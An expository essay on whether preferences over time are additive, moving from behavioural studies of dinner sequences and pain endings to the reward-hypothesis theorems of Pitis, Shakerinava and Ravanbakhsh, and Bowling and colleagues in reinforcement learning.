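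Economists have long studied another reason why preferences may not be separable. In models of habit formation, which go back to James Duesenberry's work in 1949, past consumption makes present consumption less satisfying. For example, suppose that consuming c after consuming b in the previous period gives a satisfaction of √(c − b/2), and the person starts without a habit. We can compare two streams that share their third-period consumption:

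| Third period | Value of (4, 2, …) | Value of (0, 8, …) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 2.83 + 1 = 3.83 |
| 20 | 2 + 0 + 4.36 = 6.36 | 0 + 2.83 + 4 = 6.83 |

Consuming 8 in the second period makes the third less satisfying, and this matters more when third-period consumption is modest. How a person ranks consumption in the first two periods therefore depends on the third, which violates initial-tradeoff independence. Habits also violate stationarity because, as Kochov points out, stationarity implies history independence, meaning that past consumption doesn't affect how a person ranks future consumption.

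But this kind of habit does not explain the students' choices. A French dinner would make the next weekend's dinner less satisfying, and with diminishing utility the loss would be greater for a dinner at home than for a lobster dinner. Adding the lobster dinner should therefore have made the students more willing to have the French dinner on the second weekend, but it made them less willing.

Loewenstein and Prelec ruled out a wider class of explanations by inserting an extra weekend at home after each of the first two weekends. The French dinner was now on weekend one or three, and the lobster dinner on weekend five. Among 51 museum visitors, 88% preferred the later French dinner when no lobster dinner followed, but only 49% did when one followed. If the value of a sequence were a sum of terms that each depended on two consecutive weekends, the lobster dinner would add the same amount to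 both options, because the fourth weekend was at home in each. No such sum can therefore produce the reversal.

### Measuring improvement and spread

To represent both tastes, Loewenstein and Prelec compare each sequence with one that spreads the same total utility evenly. If there are n periods with utilities u₁ to uₙ, let

dₜ = (t/n)(u₁ + … + uₙ) − (u₁ + … + uₜ).

When dₜ is positive, the person has received less than an even share by period t, so better times lie ahead on average. The value of the sequence is

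Σuₜ + βΣdₜ + σΣ|dₜ|.

A positive β represents a preference for improvement, and a negative σ represents a dislike of uneven spreading. This β is not the present-bias factor from the earlier experiments.

If σ is zero, the value is an ordinary weighted sum, because Σdₜ equals Σ(t − (n+1)/2)uₜ. The weight t − (n+1)/2 is half the difference between the days of anticipation and the days of recollection that an event provides. For example, a good event on day four of five provides three days of anticipation and one of recollection, so this weight is 1. People can therefore care about anticipation and memory in this way and still have additive preferences.

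A negative σ breaks separability. In the dinner example, suppose eating at home has utility 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster dinner 2. With β = 0.1 and σ = −0.3, option B is better than A (0.8 versus 0.6), but C is better than D (2.8 versus 2.6).

To estimate β and σ, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 52 museum visitors to rate 30 orderings of one very enjoyable weekend, two moderately enjoyable ones and two boring ones. β was positive for 77% of the visitors, and σ was negative for 67%. On average, the model's predictions correlated with the visitors' ratings at 0.52, compared with 0.38 for a discounted sum. When the discount factor was capped at 1, the correlation for the discounted sum fell to 0.08.

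The average estimates were β = 0.28 and σ = −0.13. With these values, the model ranks D above C, so it does not predict the students' reversal for an average visitor. With the utilities above, a person who likes improvement will reverse only if σ is larger in magnitude than β.

In a second study, 57 visitors rated sequences of weekends. Several sequences had one weekend in common, which was either boring or very enjoyable. If preferences were separable, changing this shared weekend would not affect how those sequences ranked against each other. In 29 of 36 comparisons, the ranks moved in the direction the model predicted. For instance, making the last weekend very enjoyable lowered the rank of a sequence whose fourth weekend was already very enjoyable, and raised the rank of one that had been getting steadily worse.

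The time limit people have in mind also affects how they spread events. Another 101 visitors said when they would use two coupons for fancy dinners. Those without a deadline planned to wait an average of 3.3 weeks for the first dinner and 13.1 weeks for the second, compared with 7.7 and 31.1 weeks for those with a two-year deadline. A deadline only removes options, so it should not make anyone with a fixed ranking wait longer. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that people without a deadline had a shorter period in mind, perhaps about four months, so the two-year deadline led others to spread the dinners further apart.

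### Pain with a milder ending

The people in these studies imagined future events, but in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked people to choose between experiences they had just had. In one trial, each of 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, he held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 seconds more while the water warmed to about 15°C. Average discomfort fell from 8.3 to 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 14 during the extra 30 seconds, which were therefore still unpleasant.

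The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat; 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. In a second experiment, without the continuous discomfort ratings, 24 of 37 people did the same.

Let p be the first 60 seconds, m the milder discomfort and 0 an ordinary 30 seconds with a dry hand. If someone prefers no discomfort to mild discomfort when nothing has happened before, but chooses the longer trial, then

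(0, 0) ≻ (0, m), but (p, m) ≻ (p, 0).

No sum can represent these preferences, because the value of the last 30 seconds would have to satisfy both v₂(0) > v₂(m) and v₂(m) > v₂(0). Choosing the longer episode also violates temporal monotonicity, the condition that adding pain to the end of an episode makes it worse. The experiment did not test the first preference directly, but Kahneman and colleagues believe that few of the students would have refused a dry towel after 60 seconds.

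The researchers explain the choice by the peak–end rule, under which people judge an episode by the average of its worst moment and its last. These were about 8.3 and 5.7 in the longer trial, an average of 7.0, and both were about 8.4 in the shorter trial. In an earlier study, people judged someone else's discomfort from ratings made every five minutes. They judged the sequence 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although its total discomfort was greater.

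This rule ignores duration. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed people pleasant and unpleasant film clips in short versions and in versions three times as long. The clips' best and worst moments and their endings predicted people's overall judgments, and adding duration did not improve the prediction. A reward learned from such judgments could also wrongly ignore duration.

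In 1996, Redelmeier and Kahneman reported similar results for 154 patients undergoing colonoscopy and 133 undergoing lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones. Patients' memories of their total pain were strongly related to the worst pain and the pain of the last three minutes. They did not remember long procedures as especially unpleasant, although the colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes.

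A randomized trial then tested whether a different ending would change how patients remembered the procedure. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Pain at the end averaged 1.7 out of 10 with the modified procedure and 2.5 with the ordinary one. Patients later rated the whole experience at 4.4 for the modified procedure and 4.9 for the ordinary one.

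The trial provides good evidence that endings matter, but weaker evidence that patients preferred more total pain. The modified procedure lasted about a minute longer on average, but its average pain was slightly lower, so multiplying average pain by average duration gives about the same total for both groups. Patients' ratings also correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44), final pain (0.33) or duration (0.10). A 2022 meta-analysis by Balca Alaybek and colleagues found that the overall average predicted people's judgments about as well as the peak and the end did, and that duration had almost no effect.

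Judging an episode by its average pain still violates separability, because adding a minute of mild pain lowers the average of a very painful episode but raises the average of a painless one. So the case against summing momentary pain does not depend on whether the peak–end rule correctly describes memory.

### Correlated luck and early news

Experiments with lotteries test additive independence, the stronger condition that an additive expected utility requires. Correlation-averse people violate it, because they would rather be sure of one good day than gamble on two or none. In 2018, Steffen Andersen, Glenn Harrison and colleagues reported that people were correlation averse over lotteries that paid income at different dates, and concluded that an additive utility did not describe their preferences. Kirsten Rohde and Xiao Yu later also found correlation aversion, using a method that did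 not assume any particular utility function.

In other experiments, people choose when to learn the result of a lottery. Alexander Brown and Hwagyun Kim reported in 2014 that most of their participants preferred to find out early, as Epstein–Zin preferences with the usual parameters predict. But Kirby Nielsen found in 2020 that people were more inclined to want early resolution when the choice was described as being about receiving information than when it was described as being about a lottery with two stages. As in the earlier coin example, a preference for early news conflicts with any expected utility over streams, additive or not. Counting the pleasure or worry of waiting as an outcome would remove the conflict, since the timing would then affect what people experience.

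### When experience must add up

Are people making a mistake when they neglect duration? Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin gave an argument that they are in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). They start from a record of how good or bad a person feels at each moment, with zero as a neutral feeling, and propose three axioms for the value of an episode:

- Adding a neutral stretch does not change its value.
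- Feeling better at some moments never makes it worse.
- If an episode has two parts, improving one part while leaving the other unchanged improves the whole.

They prove that these axioms hold exactly when the value of an episode is the total over time of some function of momentary feeling. This function need not be proportional to the person's ratings. For example, pain rated 8 may be more than twice as bad as pain rated 4.

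Measuring every feeling by an equivalent duration of mild pleasure shows why the values add up. Suppose a minute of delight is as good as three minutes of mild pleasure, and a minute of contentment is as good as two. If we replace each part with its equivalent, a minute of delight followed by a minute of contentment is as good as five minutes of mild pleasure. The reverse order also comes to five minutes, so the order does not matter.

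These axioms also rule out discounting. Under them, adding an hour of neutral feeling before an episode delays the episode without changing its value, so a pleasure counts the same whenever it comes.

The axioms imply that the longer cold-water trial is worse. By the first axiom, adding 30 neutral seconds to the shorter trial makes it neither better nor worse. Replacing those neutral seconds with discomfort gives the longer trial, which is worse by the third axiom.

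The additive representation depends mainly on the third axiom, which is a form of separability. Someone who thinks the value of one part of a sequence can depend on another part will not accept it without further argument. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin assume that the momentary record already includes everything relevant, such as dread, relief and the pleasure of remembering. With that assumption, the axiom is plausible for physical pain. Nobody in the cold-water study mentioned an advantage that made the extra discomfort worthwhile, and the students wrongly remembered the longer trial as causing less discomfort overall. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that choosing the longer trial was a mistake, because the students chose the less unpleasant memory without meaning to suffer more for it.

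A doctor might still have a good reason to prolong a procedure. If a milder ending leads more patients to return for screening, the health benefits could outweigh the extra discomfort. In the colonoscopy trial, 53% of patients who had the modified procedure later returned for another, compared with 48% of the others. This difference was not statistically clear, but after adjustment for patients' histories, reasons for the procedure and findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher with the modified procedure (95% confidence interval 2% to 96%). This reason for prolonging the procedure is compatible with an additive model, since the later benefits can be included in the sum. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, also argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma, although they may challenge common assumptions about pain.

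The case for calling the dinner choices mistakes is much weaker. A person can prefer well-spaced treats without misremembering anything, and while fully understanding the choice. Loewenstein and Prelec write that economists have never found additivity over time compelling as a standard of rationality, because consumption at one time can reasonably affect the value of consumption at another.

### The shape of a life

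The philosopher David Velleman argued in "Well-Being and Time" (1991) that the value of a life is not the sum of how well it goes at each moment. He compared two lives with the same total well-being, one that starts badly and improves and one that starts well and declines. Most people would think the improving life better. This judgment alone does not rule out a weighted sum, since later years could have more weight, as in the preference for rising wages.

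Velleman also argues that the meaning of events affects how good a life is. Suppose two people each have ten unhappy years of marriage, then many happy ones. One divorces and finds happiness with someone else, so the first marriage was a waste. The other stays, and the couple build a happy marriage on what they learned from their troubles. Velleman thinks the second life can be better even if the two people are equally well off at every moment. If he is right, no formula that uses only momentary well-being can rank the lives correctly, whatever weights or interactions it includes.

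John Broome's *Weighing Lives* (2004) examines separability between times for whole populations as well as single lives. Suppose either one person lives for 80 years, or two people live for 40 years each, one after the other. In both cases, exactly one person is alive each year, always with the same well-being. If goodness were separable between times, we could value each year without knowing who was alive in the others, and the two cases would be equally good. Anyone who thinks one long life is better than two short ones must reject separability. Broome argues that we should first value each person's life as a whole, then combine the lives.

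A person could accept this argument and still value each life as the sum of its yearly well-being, then combine the lives by a rule that favors longer ones. Velleman's example more directly challenges using a sum for one person's future.

### Including the past in the present

A defender of separability can reply that the sequences in these examples do not have the same outcomes at each moment. A dinner after a week at home is a different experience from a dinner after a week of restaurants. The happy years of the reconciled couple may include the satisfaction of having overcome their troubles. If we describe each moment fully, including anticipation, memory and meaning, perhaps the values will add up.

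This works well for habits. In the earlier example, the satisfaction from consuming c after b was √(c − b/2). If we count b as part of the present outcome, each period's value depends only on that period's outcome, and the total is the sum of these values. A designer could do the same by including the person's current habit level in the agent's observations.

But if we can add anything to the description, the reply makes separability empty, because no choice could count as evidence against it. We could include the whole past in every outcome. As with the history-dependent reward for watering the plant, a sum could then represent any utility over futures, including one based on the peak–end rule.

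Redescription also undermines the proofs. To test separability, we have to change the outcome in one period while keeping the others fixed. If the description of the third weekend includes what happened on the first, we can't change the first alone. Debreu's theorem assumes that outcomes in different periods can be combined freely, so it no longer applies.

Broome had proposed a limit on redescription in *Weighing Goods* (1991): we should treat two outcomes as different only if the difference could justify a preference. Under this rule, we could distinguish a dinner that someone has looked forward to from one that comes as a surprise, but not two identical minutes of pain merely because the person will later forget one of them. However, applying the rule requires judging which differences could justify a preference, and people who disagree about whether the shape of a life matters will disagree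 about that too.

A designer also needs to know how much of the past the description must include. For the habit in our example, the previous period's consumption is enough. The taste for even spreading that Loewenstein and Prelec describe requires the total utility so far and the total for the whole sequence, which the agent may not know until the end. The meaning of a marriage's early troubles may depend on many details of what came before and on what the couple later make of those troubles, so a short record may not be enough.

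## Axioms for reward in reinforcement learning, 2019 to 2023

Between 2019 and 2023, three groups of reinforcement learning theorists proved formal versions of the reward hypothesis. They asked which preferences can be represented by a reward that depends only on the latest step. They fixed the definition of a step in advance, because otherwise additivity could be preserved by including the whole past in the current step. Each group added conditions about time to the expected utility axioms, and all three reached nearly the same formula, in which the value of a future is a reward plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. They disagreed about what a goal is a ranking of, which discount factors to allow, and whether the formula still counts as a sum of rewards.

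### A goal that no constant discount fits

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Pitis assigned utilities to seven routes:

| Route | Assigned utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
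| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |
| Start on middle, jump to low at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start on middle, walk one step, then jump to low | 70 | 70 |
| Start on high, jump to middle and then to low | 70 | 70 |
| Start on high, walk one step, then jump twice | 60 | 60 |

Suppose we try to represent these utilities with a constant γ and one reward for each action on each path. Walking one step on the middle path before jumping lowers the utility from 80 to 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 80γ. On the high path, the same delay lowers the utility from 70 to 60, so the reward must be 60 − 70γ, which is 10(1 − γ) less. Repeating a step forever multiplies its reward by 1/(1 − γ). The rewards therefore make walking the middle path forever worth 10 more than walking the high path forever, whatever γ is, although its assigned utility is 50 lower.

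The conflict disappears if each path has its own discount factor. Suppose a step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875, and a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5. Delaying the jump then gives 0.875 × 80 = 70 on the middle path and 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 on the high path. Staying forever gives 0 on the middle path and 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50 on the high path, as required.

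Pitis made up these utilities, so the example does not show that real goals need a varying discount. Some might, however, because steps can differ in length. As Pitis notes, a discount factor depends on how long a step lasts, just as a yearly interest rate is higher than a monthly one. If a step on the high path took about five times as long as a step on the middle path, the factors 0.5 and 0.875 would reflect the same hourly discount rate.

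### Preferences over states and policies

Pitis ranked prospects, each of which combines a starting state s with a policy Π to follow from there, and argued that a goal should not rank histories or policies alone. A history records what happened but not what the agent risked. If a robot passed close to a dangerous area without entering it, we may want to know how it would have behaved inside. A ranking of policies alone depends on where the agent starts, because one policy may be better than another in one part of the environment but worse elsewhere.

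The ranking of later policies at a state s must not depend on the date or on how the agent reached s. If it depends on either, the designer can split the states until it no longer does, treating two histories as the same state only if they end in the same original state and lead to the same ranking of later policies. Even a finite environment may then need infinitely many states.

Four of Pitis's seven axioms are the expected utility axioms, applied to lotteries over prospects. The other three are:

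- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: if two policies produce the same process from state s, they are equally good there.
- Dynamic consistency: taking action a and then following Π is better than taking a and then following Ω exactly when, given the chances of each next state after a, following Π is better than following Ω.
- Horizon continuity: the utility of following Π for n steps and Ω afterwards approaches the utility of following Π forever as n grows.

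From these axioms Pitis derived the formula

U(s, a then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)],

where s′ is the next state and Γ(s, a) is a positive discount factor. The proof uses Epstein's uniqueness argument. For a fixed s and a, dynamic consistency means that the left side and the expected utility on the right rank later policies in the same way, so they differ only by a shift R and a scale Γ.

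Every Markov decision process with a constant discount factor below 1 satisfies all seven axioms. But the cliff utilities satisfy them too, so the axioms do not imply a constant discount.

Applying expected utility to prospects requires comparing prospects that start in different states, although an agent on the high path never gets to choose to start on the low path. Pitis likens the comparison to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. A designer who can set the agent's internal state before switching it on is in a somewhat similar position.

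### Discount factors above one

The discount factor Γ can exceed 1 in Pitis's theorem. Meyer and Epstein had ruled this out by considering endless repetition of the same outcome, but Pitis objected that some repetitions are impossible. A chess program, for example, need not assign a value to an endless series of the same opening move.

To show that such a factor can be harmless, Pitis changed the cliff example so that an agent trying to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle path, from which it jumps down. Let the step's reward be 25 and its factor 1.2. The utility U of this plan satisfies

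U = 25 + 1.2 × (½U + ½ × 80),

so U = 182.5. An agent that never tripped would collect an infinite total, but the probability of never tripping is zero. Since the agent remains on the high path only half the time, the weight on staying there shrinks by a factor of 0.6 per step. Horizon continuity therefore requires discounting in the long run but not at every step.

### What a constant discount gets right

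A constant discount can still describe the best behavior. Let U\*(s) be the utility of acting optimally from s, and U\*(s, a) the utility of taking a first and acting optimally afterwards. Pitis proved that for any γ below 1, the reward

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γE[U\*(s′)]

makes the same policy optimal and gives it the correct value in every state. No other reward does this while also giving the correct value to every single departure from the optimal policy. The last column of the cliff table uses these rewards with γ = 0.9. For example, a step along the high path has a reward of 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. The values are correct for the routes that delay the jump by one step, but wrong for the two that never leave a worse path.

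Pitis also derived the size of the error. For a policy that stays in one state forever, the result reduces to

U = V + (γ − Γ)/(1 − Γ) × (V\* − V),

where V is the policy's value under the constant discount and V\* is the best possible value. On the high path, V\* − V is 70 + 30 = 100 and the fraction is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so we must add 80 to −30 to get the true utility of 50. On the middle path, V\* − V is also 100, but the fraction is only 0.2, so we add 20 to −20. The error therefore grows with the policy's shortfall, and it can reverse the order of two bad policies.

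This matters if the environment changes. If a rockfall closes the low path, an agent with the constant-discount rewards will jump from the high path to the middle one and stay there, because it values jumping at −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20 and staying on the high path at −30. With Pitis's varying factors, staying on the high path is worth 50 and jumping is worth −2. So a reward can produce perfect behavior in one environment and still misrepresent the goal.

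### From memorylessness to potentials

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, started from simpler objects, finite histories of transitions between known states. They added one of three increasingly strict axioms to the expected utility axioms and worked out what form the utility must take. Their running example is a small graph of states, which we can picture as a country walk:

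station → trail or road → inn → lake or car park

The walker likes the trail at least as much as the road for the first leg, and the lake at least as much as the car park for the second. The table gives possible utilities for the four complete walks under each set of axioms.

| Walk | Expected utility axioms only | With memorylessness | With additivity | With path-obliviousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
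| Trail, lake | 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 7 |
| Trail, car park | 5 | 1.4 | 5 | 6 |
| Road, lake | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Road, car park | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The expected utility axioms alone allow a walker to prefer the lake if she reached the inn by the trail, but the car park if she came by the road. An agent acting for her would have to remember at the inn which way it came.

Memorylessness prevents this. It requires that putting the same history in front of two lotteries never changes the preference between them. By the same uniqueness argument that Epstein and Pitis used, the utility of a transition t followed by a history h is then

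u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h),

where m(t) can be any positive number. In the table, the lake is worth 5 and the car park 4. The trail has a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0.1, and the road has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. The lake is now better after either route, so the agent can forget the past. Yet the walk with the better option on both legs is worth 1.5 and the walk with the worse option on both is worth 4, because taking the trail makes everything afterwards matter less.

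Additivity excludes this too. Take any two histories h₁ and h₂ that end in the same state, any lotteries A and B that continue from there, any other lotteries C and D, and any probability p. The axiom requires that

p(h₁·A) + (1−p)C ≽ p(h₁·B) + (1−p)D

exactly when the same holds with h₂ in place of h₁. The utility is then a plain sum of rewards.

To see why every multiplier must be 1, let ε be the empty history and set its utility to 0. A fair coin toss between h and ε is as good as one between ε and h. Additivity lets us put t in front of the first prize in each toss, so a toss between t·h and ε is as good as one between t and h. Equating expected utilities and cancelling the factor of 1/2 gives r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h). So m(t) = 1 whenever some h that can follow t has nonzero utility. Otherwise m(t) makes no difference, and we can set it to 1.

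The choice between these coin tosses resembles the earlier one between an all-or-nothing lottery and a guaranteed good day. One toss gives both t and h or neither, while the other gives exactly one of them. Additivity, unlike memorylessness, therefore requires indifference to whether the outcomes are correlated.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's sum of rewards has no discounting, but a designer can simulate a constant discount by having the process end at random. If every step has a 10% chance of being the last, each step of delay multiplies a reward's expected value by 0.9.

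Path-obliviousness applies when only the result matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess as an example, in contrast to figure skating, where the performance itself counts. Under this axiom, any two histories with the same starting and final states are equally good. If every state is reachable from some starting state, there is a function φ, called a potential, such that the utility of a history is φ(final state) − φ(starting state). In the table, φ is 0 at the station, 2 at the inn, 7 at the lake and 6 at the car park. The walker must now be indifferent between the trail and the road, because both lead from the station to the inn.

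When a reward is a difference of potentials, every round trip earns a total of zero. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that adding such a difference to a reward leaves the optimal behavior unchanged, so potentials are useful even for goals that depend on the path. Abel and Ho give the example of a marathon runner who wants to motivate herself to improve daily. If she rewards herself for running faster than the day before, she must penalize herself equally for running slower. Otherwise she could collect endless rewards by slowing down and speeding up again.

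Additivity also removes the need for Pitis's veil of ignorance. If we know only the walker's preferences over walks from the station, we can still calculate the utility of going from the inn to the lake by subtracting the utility of the trail from the utility of reaching the lake by the trail. Preferences from one starting state therefore determine the utility of every history that can follow from it.

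### What it means to prefer a policy

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh assumed that the designer knows the environment's states. Bowling and colleagues dropped this assumption and worked with histories of observations and actions, in environments where the next observation may depend on the entire past. They first had to make the reward hypothesis precise, which took four assumptions:

- A goal is a preference relation over lotteries over finite histories.
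- One policy is at least as good as another in an environment if there is some number N such that, for every n from N onward, the lottery over n-step histories that it produces is at least as good.
- Maximizing cumulative reward means that each transition t has a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. One policy is at least as good as another if its expected discounted total after n steps is at least as high for every n from some point onward.
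- The hypothesis is true if, for every goal, some r and γ rank policies in the same way as the goal does.

This formula also covers tasks in which only the average reward per step matters. If γ = 1 at every step, the policy with the higher average eventually has the higher total.

Comparing policies "from some point onward" is von Weizsäcker's overtaking criterion again, so it can leave some pairs unranked even if the designer's preferences over finite histories are complete.

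Bowling and colleagues also cover preferences held by a designer who observes more than the agent does. The designer computes the rewards from their own observations, multiplies them by the discount factors and passes the results to the agent. A designer who tracks how often a plant has been watered can therefore reward a robot that has no moisture sensor.

### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues wanted an axiom that uses only preferences but still describes how much one future is better than another. Suppose the difference between A and B is α times the difference between C and D:

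u(A) − u(B) = α(u(C) − u(D)).

If we move the negative terms across and divide by 1 + α, we get

1/(1+α) u(A) + α/(1+α) u(D) = 1/(1+α) u(B) + α/(1+α) u(C).

As with equal differences earlier, this amounts to indifference between two lotteries.

Now let t be a transition, and suppose that putting t in front of A and B multiplies the difference between them by γ(t). Substitute t·A and t·B for the first pair, and A and B for the second, and write q for 1/(1 + γ(t)). The result is temporal γ-indifference:

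q(t·A) + (1−q)B ~ q(t·B) + (1−q)A.

This indifference must hold for all lotteries A and B, with the same γ(t) each time. If γ(t) = ½, a two-thirds chance of t·A and a one-third chance of B is as good as a two-thirds chance of t·B and a one-third chance of A. If γ(t) = 1, all these chances become one half, so the person must not care whether t delays A or B, even if one is far better.

The plant owner's preferences violate this axiom. Let t be watering the plant, A leaving it alone and B watering it. With the earlier utilities, u(t·A) − u(t·B) is 1 − 0 = 1, while u(A) − u(B) is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The factor would have to be −5/3, which is negative because watering the plant reverses the owner's preference between A and B.

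### The Markov Reward Theorem

The theorem is that preferences over lotteries over finite histories satisfy the expected utility axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a utility u and a reward r such that u(ε) = 0, the average of u ranks lotteries correctly, and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and history h.

To prove that the axioms imply the formula, use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to obtain a utility u, and shift it so that u(ε) = 0. Define r(t) as u(t), the utility of a history that contains only t. Now apply temporal γ-indifference with A = h and B = ε. Since t·ε is just t, and q is again 1/(1 + γ(t)), the two lotteries have equal expected utility when

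q u(t·h) + (1−q)u(ε) = q u(t) + (1−q)u(h).

Multiplying by 1 + γ(t) and using u(ε) = 0 gives u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Applying this to each transition in turn, we find that the utility of a whole history t₁, t₂, t₃, … is

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + ….

For the converse, suppose the formula holds. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the expected utility axioms. Averaging the formula over the histories in a lottery A gives u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), and the same is true for B. Therefore

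u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = r(t) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B).

Rearranging gives u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A). Dividing by 1 + γ(t) turns the two sides into the expected utilities of the two lotteries in the axiom, so the person is indifferent between them. ∎

The result carries over to policies because the expected utility of a policy's n-step histories is its expected discounted total reward after n steps. The designer prefers one policy to another if and only if the first policy's expected total is at least as high as the second's from some n onward.

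### Recovering the reward and the discount

The proof also shows how to find r and γ from a person's preferences. The reward r(t) is u(t). If t happens twice in a row, u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), so whenever u(t) is not zero,

γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1.

For example, suppose t is the delivery of a parcel. We ask the designer to choose a probability p so that two deliveries with probability p, and nothing otherwise, are as good as one certain delivery. Then u(t) = p × u(t·t), so γ(t) = 1/p − 1. A designer who answers 10/19, or about 53%, has a discount factor of 0.9. An answer of ½ gives a factor of 1, and an answer of 1 gives a factor of 0, since the second delivery adds nothing. An answer below ½ gives a factor above 1, which Bowling and colleagues do not allow.

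Their algorithm does this for every transition. It sorts all the single and doubled transitions from worst to best, then for each one searches for the lottery between the worst and the best that is equally good. For n such histories, the number of steps grows roughly as n log n.

The formula for γ(t) fails if u(t) = 0, as it might for an uneventful step. We can then calculate γ(t) = (u(t·h) − u(t))/u(h) using any history h with nonzero utility. If there is no such history, the person is indifferent between all futures, and any discount factor works.

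The algorithm assumes that the preferences satisfy the axioms, and its questions cannot fully test this assumption. Any answer for p between ½ and 1 gives an acceptable factor, even if the person's preferences after t depend on t in a complicated way. Testing the axiom requires asking about a history the algorithm did not use, such as t followed by a different transition s, and checking whether that history's utility is r(t) + γ(t)r(s).

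### Transitions after which nothing matters

If γ(t) = 0, temporal γ-indifference reduces to t·A ~ t·B for all A and B, so nothing that happens after t matters, as at the end of a game. Memorylessness rules out such transitions, because it requires t·A to be strictly better than t·B whenever A is strictly better than B.

Given the expected utility axioms, the two axioms are equivalent if γ(t) can be any positive number. Bowling and colleagues state the equivalence for any nonnegative γ(t), but it fails at zero, and their proof assumes γ(t) is positive. The Markov Reward Theorem is unaffected because its proof works for γ(t) = 0.

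Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, repaired memorylessness by adding an exception. Putting an event before lotteries must either preserve all preferences between them or make them all equally good. Events of the second kind end the task and have a multiplier of zero. The axiom still allows multipliers above 1, so it is more permissive than temporal γ-indifference.

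Shakerinava and colleagues also showed that the discount is constant if temporal γ-indifference holds with the same γ for every event. This condition is stricter than ordinary practice, since a game with a discount factor of 0.9 until it ends has two factors, 0.9 during play and 0 at the end.

### The economic ancestors

All of these axioms except path-obliviousness closely resemble axioms from the economics of the 1960s and 1970s. Pitis also drew on Matthew Sobel, who in 1975 studied sequential decisions using only the order of preferences.

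| Axiom in reinforcement learning | Economic ancestor |
|---|---|
| Dynamic consistency | Koopmans's stationarity, and similar axioms of Sobel and of Kreps and Porteus |
| Horizon continuity | Sobel's countable transitivity; it plays much the same role as tail robustness |
| Memorylessness | Stationarity for lotteries, as in Meyer and Epstein |
| Additivity | Debreu's separability and, for lotteries, additive independence |
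| Temporal γ-indifference | Koopmans, Diamond and Williamson's time perspective, with a definite factor for each transition |

The central formula, r(t) + γ(t)u(h), also appeared in earlier work. Epstein's U(c, d) = u(c) + b(c)U(d) has the same form, and Pitis describes Meyer's and Epstein's versions as identical to his own except for the limit on the discount factor.

The later theorists added axioms mostly because their setting differs from Debreu's. His theorem assumes that outcomes in different periods can be combined freely, but in reinforcement learning the environment limits which outcomes can follow one another. A walker, for example, cannot go from the station to the lake without passing the inn. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give this restriction as their reason for needing stronger axioms.

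Using finite histories also fixes the zero point of utility. With infinite streams and a varying discount, subtracting a constant from every utility changed the rewards unevenly and could reverse their order. Setting u(ε) = 0 for the empty history ε removes this freedom, so the rewards are unique up to a choice of unit, and a positive reward means that the transition is better than nothing happening. But the designer must be able to compare histories of different lengths, including the empty one.

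### Was the hypothesis settled?

Bowling and colleagues describe their result in "Settling the Reward Hypothesis" as a list of the requirements that a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than a "simple affirmation or refutation" of it. The requirements are the four expected utility axioms and temporal γ-indifference.

In interpreting the theorem, Abel and colleagues single out the completeness and independence axioms as restrictive and recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals.

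Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept that the hypothesis is "axiomatically settled" on its own terms but argue that living things do not satisfy the axioms. Against completeness, they argue that evolution produces organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and that there is no fact about which is better. This is weak evidence, since the axiom concerns how one agent ranks its own futures, which a grasshopper might do without any ranking of species. Their argument against independence is stronger. An animal may need to keep a risk below a lethal limit rather than trade it off against food, and goals with such constraints can violate independence.

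The three groups also disagree about what their nearly identical formulas mean for the hypothesis. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh count the multiplier as a second signal, so they conclude that memoryless preferences may need more than cumulative reward. Bowling and colleagues treat it as a discount factor within the cumulative sum. Only a plain sum of rewards supports the hypothesis on the first reading, but the second also allows a discount factor that varies between transitions.

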